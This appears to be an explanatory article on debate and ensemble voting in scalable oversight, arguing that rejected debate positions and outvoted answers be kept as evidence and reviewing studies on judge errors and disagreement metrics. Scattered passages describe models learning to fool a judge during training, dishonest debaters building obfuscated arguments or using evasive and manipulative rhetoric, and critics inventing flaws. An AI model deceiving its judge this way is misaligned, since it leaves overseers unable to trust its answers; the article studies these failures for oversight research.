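# Keeping the losing side of AI debates and outvoted model answers as evidence

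## Debates, ensembles and what they discard

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks one. An ensemble is several models, or several samples from one model, answering the same question, usually with a vote to decide which answer to use. Researchers use both methods to get better answers than a single model gives, and they also use debate to train models whose work people can no longer check unaided. They normally make no further use of the losing side of a debate, which includes the rejected answer and the arguments and evidence for it, or of outvoted answers, which only a minority of the ensemble gave.

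Some of the discarded material may be worth keeping, because judges and majorities make mistakes and a decision that was sound when made can later become unsound. Courts and intelligence agencies keep dissenting views on file for such cases. Few studies have tested the same practice in AI systems from end to end, though many have measured parts of it.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way to train systems more capable than the people supervising them. They began from a ladder of difficulty. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture. Others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well: few people could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, yet anyone can see whether it landed. Higher up are tasks where the person cannot tell a good result from a bad one, because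 the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too complicated. For these, Irving and colleagues suggested that a second system of equal ability look for the flaws and that the first one answer back, until the disagreement has shrunk to a point the person can check. The game runs as follows:

1. Both systems receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
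4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system learns to raise its own chance of winning.

Debate depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. If it is, a weak judge can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. In their formal analogy, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one system's answer. The same judge watching perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be far larger and includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves.

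In their one machine experiment, a small image classifier acted as judge and saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each declared a digit in advance and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, conceded that people might be poor judges.

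A debate also leaves out arguments before the judge rules, so even a complete transcript contains only those that a debater thought worth making. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows only this line of argument. Nobody mentions that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer or that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States, and a debater who switched to Hawaii halfway through would lose. The hope is that one line of argument chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

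In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but in many later experiments the researchers assign the answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false, and gave one statement to each of two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy wrote three turns of at most 100 words, without seeing the other's turn from the same round. A person or a weaker model then read the transcript, picked a statement and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a looser format in which one system proposes a solution and a critic is free to agree or disagree.

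When debate is used to train a model, the judge's ruling becomes a numerical reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model propose solutions to mathematics problems and a second copy of it criticise them, then polled a weaker judge model eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A model trained against the judge alone soon learned to fool it, while debate kept the judge's rulings reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the reward does not record the reasons for the two dissenting votes. Irving and colleagues also point out that a system trained this way need not debate once it is in use. If it only states its answer, there is no losing side to keep.

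### How an ensemble votes

An ensemble can be a single model asked many times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each question and returned the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method counts only the final answers and discards the reasoning that led to them.

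Other ensembles poll several different models. Some researchers also use the term multi-agent "debate" for models that discuss a question among themselves and then vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, and it is better understood as an ensemble whose members confer before voting.

The mathematical case for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose three voters choose between two answers, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.343 (0.7³), and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.441 (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such voters, the figure rises to about 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. When voters do worse than chance, voting lowers accuracy. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority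 is right only 35.2% of the time.

The result depends on voters erring independently. If three voters are each right 70% of the time but always err together, their majority is also right 70% of the time. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original theorem also requires equally competent voters, each better than chance, choosing between exactly two options. Language models fit several of these conditions poorly, especially independence, because their errors often fall on the same cases, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes.

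*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on roughly 14% of the questions. Part of that 14% is luck, because when fifteen models choose among a few options, at least one will sometimes guess correctly. The tally also does not show which minority answer is correct.

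Systems that take a vote usually discard the margin as well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone looks at the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, the chance is 84.5%. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3 and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so a margin of two gives odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. A 10–4 split gives a 99.4% chance. A system that reports only the winning answer hides this difference. The true figures will differ if the advisers are not independent, but discarding the margin would still lose information.

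### One question through both procedures

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debate rules that a team at OpenAI developed in late 2019, with human experts standing in for AI systems. In one of their physics questions, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. Does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts? The exchange below is invented but follows the main steps of their rules.

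One debater has to defend "it stays the same". The debater argues that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the cube melts into that same weight of water and exactly fills the gap it leaves. The opponent, defending "it rises", objects that the bubble makes the cube float high, so more of it has yet to come down into the glass, and that the calculation works only if the water is fresh. The first debater challenges both objections. Under the rules, the debate continues on only one challenged objection, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. If that objection is the bubble, the first debater replies that a bubble adds volume but almost no weight, and that only weight decides how much water the cube pushes aside. The judge agrees, and "it stays the same" wins.

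Nobody has answered the objection about salt, though it is a good one. Salt water is denser than fresh water, so the floating ice cube displaces less of it than the volume of its meltwater, and the level rises as the cube melts. Debate designs for very capable systems often narrow the argument like this on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debaters who focus on one branch of an argument and a human judge who rules only on the last sub-problem.

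If we ask one model the question nine times, six samples might answer "stays the same", two "falls" and one "rises". In this example, both "falls" samples make the same mistake about the bubble, while the "rises" sample mentions that the water might be salty. A majority vote returns "stays the same" and discards the other three answers, without distinguishing the mistake from the useful doubt.

| Procedure | Left at the end | Dropped |
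|---|---|---|
| Debate | "Stays the same" and the ruling; in training, a reward for each debater | "Rises" and the case for it; the salt objection, which the judge never considered; the judge's reasons, unless somebody asks for them |
| Vote | "Stays the same"; sometimes the 6–2–1 count | "Falls" and "rises"; all nine lines of reasoning, including the six behind the winning answer |

### Logs and retained records

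An operator could keep a raw log of every turn, sample and vote, with the time of each. In the ice-cube debate, the log would contain the salt objection as one line of text, with nothing to show that the judge never ruled on it. Someone who learned a month later that the tank held seawater would have to suspect that the line existed before looking for it.

A retained record is a rejected position stored with its evidence and the reason for its rejection, so that somebody can judge it again. For the salt objection, it might be three sentences: the level rises if the water is salty, because salt water is denser; the debate turned to the bubble objection and nobody examined this one; the judge assumed the water was fresh. A new judge could decide the point from that in a minute. The middle sentence matters because an argument that a judge weighed and rejected deserves less of a new judge's time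 than one that nobody weighed. The new judge couldn't tell which had happened from a bare ruling, or from a confidence score like the one Carro and colleagues collected, though that score is useful for other purposes.

A log is useful in its own right because it lets people check whether a record describes the losing side fairly. It can also hold more than the judge saw. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, each debater reasoned privately before replying, and the judge saw only the reply. A second judge who also read the private reasoning would be deciding on different evidence from the first.

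### Wrong at the time, or wrong since

A rejected position is worth keeping because the judge or the vote may have decided wrongly, or because a decision that was right at the time may have become wrong since. These two reasons are easy to confuse, and the same new evidence can fit either. Suppose a technician now reports that the water in the tank is salty. If it was salty all along, the answer "it stays the same" was wrong from the start. If somebody added salt after lunch, the answer was correct in the morning and became wrong later.

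Logicians who study belief change distinguish revision from update. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. A reasoner who learns that the basket contains no banana revises by ruling out the banana and concluding that the basket holds an apple. If the reasoner learns instead that somebody has just removed the banana, if there was one, they have to update each possibility separately. A basket that held the apple still does, and one that held the banana is now empty, so the right conclusion is that the basket holds an apple or nothing. A reasoner who used revision here would be sure of an apple that may not be there.

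The two kinds of failure call for different checks. If a decision may have been wrong when it was made, the check is to have a new judge review the old evidence and whatever the first judge skipped, even if nothing has changed since. If a decision may have expired, somebody has to find out whether its supporting assumptions still hold, meaning the claims whose failure would remove a reason for it. Rereading the debate doesn't help with this, because a transcript from the morning doesn't record what went into the tank after lunch. The difference also affects how to score the judge. A judge who ruled correctly while the water was fresh made no error, so an operator who counts every overturned decision as a misjudgment will underrate the judge.

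*An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* observes that new evidence by itself does not in general show whether the world has changed or the earlier belief was false. A bird believed to have a broken wing may have healed, or its wing may never have been broken. Dating a claim helps, because, as Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, "the block is on the table" can change from true to false, but the same claim tied to a particular time cannot. If the ruling on the ice cube rests on "the water was fresh at nine o'clock", a sample drawn at nine can still prove it wrong. A salty sample tested against the undated assumption "the water is fresh" shows that the assumption is false today, but not whether it was ever true.

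## Why correct arguments lose AI debates

When a debate sets one true answer against one false answer, every mistake by the judge rejects the true answer. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the true answer loses one debate in five. An operator who keeps every losing side will still store mostly false answers, as long as the judge does better than chance.

The size of 1 − A depends on the judge and on what the debate adds to the judge's knowledge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped both human and model judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. On those, debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could do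 worse when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. An honest debater can show the judge evidence from a hidden text. When there is no such text, the judge has to follow the reasoning, and that can go wrong in several ways.

### What the judge already believed

Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study covers 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models, on pairs of statements about ten topics. Before reading anything, each person chose between two general views, for instance that engineers have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not managed to. The person then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. About half the judges started from the false general view. After the debate, the judges chose between specific statements again, which showed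 who had changed their mind and in which direction.

Of these people, 92 read a debate and judged it alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with nineteen people moving from the false statement to the true one and four moving the other way. A comparison group of 80 people questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one statement, true or false. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The researchers also combined verdicts in groups of three. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% under majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when the votes were weighted by confidence.

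People's starting beliefs continued to matter after the debate. Those who began with the false general view improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they still rejected the truth more often than not.

Model judges gained less from debate. With no assigned belief, the five commercial models already chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time, and debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2. Three small open models got worse, though the drop was significant only for Gemma-3-4b. To study models that start out wrong, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each judge's instructions. Debate then significantly helped two of the five commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly moved further towards whichever belief it was given.

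The last column below applies the 1 − A rule to the accuracies that Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Debates in which the losing side was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| People who began with the true general view | 61.7% | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| People who began with the false general view | 20.0% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no assigned belief | 84.8% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
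| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 85.3% | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-4b, no assigned belief | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief assigned | 13.1% | 8.1% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief assigned | 3.5% | 20.2% | 79.8% |

The rows with an assigned belief probably exaggerate how much a model would resist changing its answer in ordinary use. The judge was instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the resistance may come from following instructions. Carro and colleagues also suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so a debate could add little.

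### Judges who give way to other judges

A correct view can also disappear when several judges discuss a debate afterward. Carro and colleagues put model judges into panels of three or seven, with a one-judge majority for one belief. The judges read a debate, answered separately, and then talked for three rounds. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models, and each judge had a different demographic persona.

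In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges gave way. They did not give way because they were wrong:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a correct answer | Minority judges who gave up an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
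| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who held the correct minority view were more confident on average, yet they gave way more often. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. The difference between the two kinds of panel is statistically significant with seven judges but not with three. Diverse panels varied both the models and the personas, so it is unclear which helped. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform panels of seven, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance.

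People who discussed a debate were about as accurate afterward (63.0% before, 62.2% after) but more confident. An operator who stores only the votes cast after a discussion will therefore lose some correct answers that judges held before it, and will see more agreement than the evidence justified.

### Style and speaking order

Judges can also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories whose culprits they knew. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same facts and were told not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Some versions relied on information the reader had seen early on, which tends to anchor later judgments. Others used logical fallacies,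 professional-sounding jargon or greater length. Each of 369 people judged one debate, drawn from 64 altered and 4 unaltered ones.

The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own. The experiment shows that some verdicts depended on style, but not that lies beat truth, because an honest debater could benefit from these techniques as much as a dishonest one. The 8.6-point figure also can't be used to estimate the effect in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten versions that had swayed at least one of six model judges and had pushed none the other way.

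Speaking order made a bigger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41% when the true accuser spoke second, so the losing side was right in 59% of the second group of debates. But the true accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may come partly from the second pair of stories being harder.

The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the other judges did (48% versus 63%). Among the 242 who explained their verdict, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others were right 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. Perhaps careful readers look for physical evidence, or perhaps some stories offered more of it.

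Dishonest debaters used cruder tactics in the human debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019. When asked whether a melting iceberg of uneven density would change the water level, one pretended not to understand the question and asked another instead. Others made vague statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them, or broke the problem down so that a series of true statements led to a false answer. Capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably find the truth. This was one reason the team moved to the stricter rules, under which the debate continues on a single objection.

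### Invented flaws

A correct answer can lose because someone reports a fault in it that isn't there. Elasky and colleagues found several such cases in their May 2026 study of weak judges, which used programming problems and grid puzzles with computer-checkable answers. They paired five stronger debaters with five weaker judges. In three of the pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing the proposer alone. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

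In one of the successes, for example, a program had to build a tree from a given number of points so that the sizes of its branches added up to a given total. When the judge saw only the program, it re-ran the sample cases and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program allowed totals too small for any tree. The judge then made up its own test, with three points and a total of 3, worked out that the smallest possible total was 5, and correctly rejected the program.

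In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked less often after a critic had spoken. The judge gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one debate, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech. The judge responded with a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero. The code has no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

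Critics made things up too, objecting to a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of debates on the grid puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of debates on programming problems. One critic, tracing a correct program step by step, left out a line that lowers a counter and reported a wrong result. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think a false trace of a program is easier to believe than a false rule for a puzzle, because worked examples quickly expose a false rule.

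In the oddest case, both debaters agreed that a program was correct, and it passes all ten tests, but the judge overruled them. The judge decided that the program sometimes wrote to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last entry, and so corrupted its data. The line of code just above that write prevents this. The judge also gave two different outputs for the same example, neither of them the program's real output. Elasky and colleagues suspect the cause was the judge's instruction to construct its own counterexample. Anyone who had kept the program and the judge's stated reason could have exposed the mistake by running the code once.

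Such a rescue is possible only if someone argued for the truth. In this format the critic may agree with the proposer, and critics missed many real faults. With Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge, the critic endorsed a wrong solution in 20.2% of debates and the judge did so in 18.5%. With the two Gemini models, both figures were 8.3%. We can't tell from the published rates how often the critic and judge were wrong in the same debate, but Elasky and colleagues found that judges in the successful pairings performed almost exactly as well as their critics, so the overlap is probably large. When the proposer, critic and judge all miss the fault, there is no correct losing side to keep, so the 1 − A rule doesn't apply directly to these debates.

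### Too few rounds

A short debate can end before the honest side has exposed a false claim. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) later reported good results with debaters who had a text that the judge could not see. These debates had more turns, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the extra turns may not explain the better results.

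Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of later rounds more directly by removing every speech after the opening statements. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. In the weakest pairing, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, with no measurable gain in accuracy. So when one good objection can settle a problem, more rounds prevent few correct answers from losing. This may not hold for long arguments, where debaters may need many rounds to reach the disputed step.

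### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes more rounds would not help, because the honest debater knows the opposing case is wrong but cannot find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated argument problem. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with very few false steps, and neither debater knows which ones are false. The honest debater can only object that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

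For example, suppose two debaters disagree about whether 8,633 is prime, and neither knows that it equals 89 × 97. The honest debater has a quick test. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. This proves that it has smaller factors without revealing them.

The dishonest debater answers with 24 short claims: 8,633 is not divisible by 2, it is not divisible by 3, and so on for every prime up to 89. These claims are enough because a number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 93. If all 24 claims were true, 8,633 would be prime, but only 23 are true.

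Suppose the judge has time to check only one claim. The honest debater has to choose it without knowing where the error is, and a random choice misses the error 23 times out of 24. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that one of the more than a dozen multiplications in Fermat's test is wrong, without being able to say which. The judge checks one and finds it correct. Each side now has a long argument that passed a spot check, and each says the other's must be wrong somewhere.

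With a number this small, anybody could do all 24 divisions. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Their dishonest debater needs only two claims, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. An honest debater who could tell which claim was false would be well on the way to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work for long. The honest debater could explain that it is easy to test whether a number is prime but hard to find its factors, so failing to identify the false claim proves little. The problem becomes serious when the honest debater has no explanation that the judge can follow.

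They report that they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is only about 74%.

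This weakens the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the false step. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano conclude, the judge can trust essentially only what the debaters could verify with their actual computing power. Later protocols try to remove the dishonest side's advantage, but the problem also affects what is worth storing. The honest debater's objection, that there is a mistake somewhere, failed to persuade the first judge and would probably fail with a second. The winner's 24 claims are more useful to keep, because someone who later discovers that 89 divides 8,633 can go straight to the last claim and see that the verdict was wrong.

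### Which losing sides to keep first

An operator who cannot keep everything needs some sign of which verdicts are least reliable. In a pool of human judgments from Carro and colleagues, 61.3% were correct. Of the 27.6% of judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were correct.

The accuracy of the less confident judgments was not reported, but it can be calculated from these figures. The confident judgments contribute 0.276 × 75.0, or 20.7, of the 61.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. The other 72.4% of judgments contribute the remaining 40.6 points, so their accuracy is 40.6 ÷ 72.4, or about 56%. By the 1 − A rule, the losing side was right in about 44% of the less confident judgments and 25% of the confident ones. In 1,000 such debates, the judges would reject 387 true answers, 318 with lower confidence and 69 with high confidence.

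So the losing sides to keep first are those that an unsure judge rejected. But discarding the losing sides of all the confident verdicts would cut storage by only 28% and lose 18% of the rejected true answers.

Whether the judge changed sides may be another sign of whether the verdict is right. Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 23 changed their answer, and 83% of those ended up right. Of the 69 who kept their first answer, 49% were right. These figures are also calculated from the reported ones, and the numbers are small. Two further groups answered after reading a debate and before discussing it. In one, 75% of those who changed their answer were right, compared with 60% of those who kept it. In the other, the figures were 56% and 53%, a gap in the same direction but too small to be useful. To collect this information, the operator would have to ask judges for their answer before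 the debate as well as after it.

Both signs come from people choosing between a true and a false statement, and they may not work for model judges. In the experiments with assigned beliefs, the commercial models reported lower confidence after the debate even in groups whose accuracy had risen. The judge that imagined a special rule for zero was almost certain of its verdict. Before using a model's confidence to decide what to discard, an operator would need to test, on questions with known answers, whether that model is right more often when it reports high confidence.

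## Disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty

A model's stated confidence may not reliably show which of its verdicts need checking. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a sign that depends less on any model's assessment of itself. To use it, an operator has to turn the disagreement into a number, so that a question on which the models split evenly ranks above one on which only one model disagreed.

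### From votes to bits

Vote entropy can be calculated from the vote counts alone. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers, where p is the fraction of the votes an answer received. It is 0 when all the votes agree and highest when they are evenly split, reaching 1 bit for two answers and about 1.58 bits for three. The nine samples on the melting ice cube, which split 6–2–1, have a vote entropy of 1.22 bits. An 8–1 split would have 0.50 bits.

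A bare vote hides how sure the voter was, so probabilities give a finer measure where the models report them. Suppose three models choose between answers A and B and give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.633, and the entropy of that average, 0.948 bits, is the total uncertainty. Part of it exists inside each model. A model that gives one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, whichever answer it prefers, so the average within-model uncertainty is also 0.469 bits. The remaining 0.479 bits come from disagreement between the models. In general:

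entropy of the average = average of the entropies + mutual information

Mutual information here measures how much knowing which model answered reduces uncertainty about the answer. If we pick one of the three models at random and let it answer according to its probabilities, an observer who doesn't know which model we picked has 0.948 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Learning which model it was reduces this to 0.469 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.479 bits.

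Suppose instead that all three models give A a probability of 0.633. Knowing which model answered then doesn't help predict the answer, because the models are all alike.

| | Models at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | Three models at 0.633 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of A | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.948 bits | 0.948 bits |
| Average within-model uncertainty | 0.469 bits | 0.948 bits |
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 0.479 bits | 0 |
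| Vote entropy, if each model votes for its favourite | 0.918 bits | 0 |

An operator who stores only the average can't tell these two cases apart afterwards, because it is 0.633 in both. But they should be handled differently. When every model is unsure, none of them has a strong argument for the other answer, and a second look will probably need new evidence. When one model is 90% sure that the other two are wrong, its reasoning may mention something they missed, and reading it takes little time.

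The individual outputs also show which models the disagreement comes from. Mutual information is the models' average distance from the group's average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the distances are 0.269, 0.269 and 0.900 bits, so the dissenting model accounts for 63% of the disagreement. If a model later turns out to be faulty, the operator can remove it and recalculate, which is impossible with the average alone.

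Researchers often call the within-model part aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance or ambiguity in the question, and the between-model part epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge. These labels don't follow from the arithmetic, since a lack of knowledge can also make a single model uncertain, and several models can disagree because the question has two good answers.

### Confident errors

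A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in every sample. Ten samples then agree, so their vote entropy is zero and a majority vote returns the wrong date. More samples don't help much. In approve-or-reject tasks, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reports a median correlation of 1.00 between the underlying errors of repeated runs of the same model, and a majority of three runs was hardly better than one run. A different model may have learned the right date or another wrong one, and the two models would then disagree. Two methods published in 2026 use such disagreement to measure uncertainty.

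Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, worked with free-text answers, where counting votes is awkward because two models can word the same answer differently. They scored each pair of answers for similarity of meaning and calculated three quantities for the model under test:

1. Within-model uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
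2. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the ensemble.
3. Between-model uncertainty is the total minus the within-model part.

A model that always gives the same answer has a within-model uncertainty of 0. If that answer has an average similarity of only 0.4 to the ensemble's answers, the between-model and total uncertainty are both 0.6, which is a reason to doubt the answer despite the model's consistency.

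The main experiments used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on ten tasks that included question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarising. For a fair comparison, total uncertainty used two answers from each of the five models, and within-model uncertainty used ten answers from one. Hamidieh and colleagues used a larger Llama model to grade the answers as right or wrong, then measured how well each uncertainty score separated the two groups. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

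Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty did better than within-model uncertainty on every task. The largest gains in AUROC were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, 0.14 on questions asked in conversation and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. With Mistral as the model under test, total uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of eleven other measures. These included the model's own token probabilities and semantic entropy, which groups a model's samples by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding between-model uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

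The gain came in the cases the method was designed to improve. Among the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples agreed most, the wrong answers had clearly higher between-model uncertainty than the right ones. Some earlier systems would have missed these errors because they consult a second model only when the first one's answers are inconsistent.

But disagreement between models was often a poor guide when used alone. If a system declines to answer the 20% of TriviaQA questions with the highest uncertainty scores, its accuracy on the rest is 69.0% using within-model uncertainty, 61.8% using between-model uncertainty and 70.2% using the total. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that disagreement predicted errors best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right. On tasks where the models got different questions right, a correct answer was often outnumbered by wrong ones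 and so received a high uncertainty score. Operators looking for correct answers among the outvoted ones are most likely to find them on these tasks.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposed a cheaper check that needs no new answers. A second model, the verifier, reads the question together with the first model's answer, and the operator looks up how probable the verifier found each token (a word or part of a word). Cross-model perplexity is then

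exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p over the answer's T tokens),

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. In their example, Llama-3-8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B finds that token improbable. If the verifier gave "1942" a probability of 0.02, the perplexity would be 50. A token with a probability of 0.8 would score 1.25.

The tests covered seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, in various pairings. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy and 0.607 for its own perplexity. The difference was largest where a model was confidently wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, cross-model perplexity reached 0.896, while OLMo-7B's own entropy was about chance at 0.503.

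Results were weaker on other tests. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the averages were 0.623 for cross-model perplexity and 0.584 for the model's own entropy. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the model's own entropy was slightly better (0.779 against 0.750). Methods that need more computation sometimes did much better. Having the verifier solve each GSM8K problem and checking whether its answer matched the original model's gave 0.898 for pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five points. But asking a verifier directly whether an answer was true worked little better than chance on most of the tests.

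The method also depends on the verifier not sharing the first model's knowledge gaps. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with supporting text, their accuracies were within a percentage point, and AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847 on the same questions. No pair had a verifier less accurate than the model it checked, so the experiments don't show whether a weaker model can work as a verifier. A verifier can also assign low probability to a correct answer because its wording is unusual.

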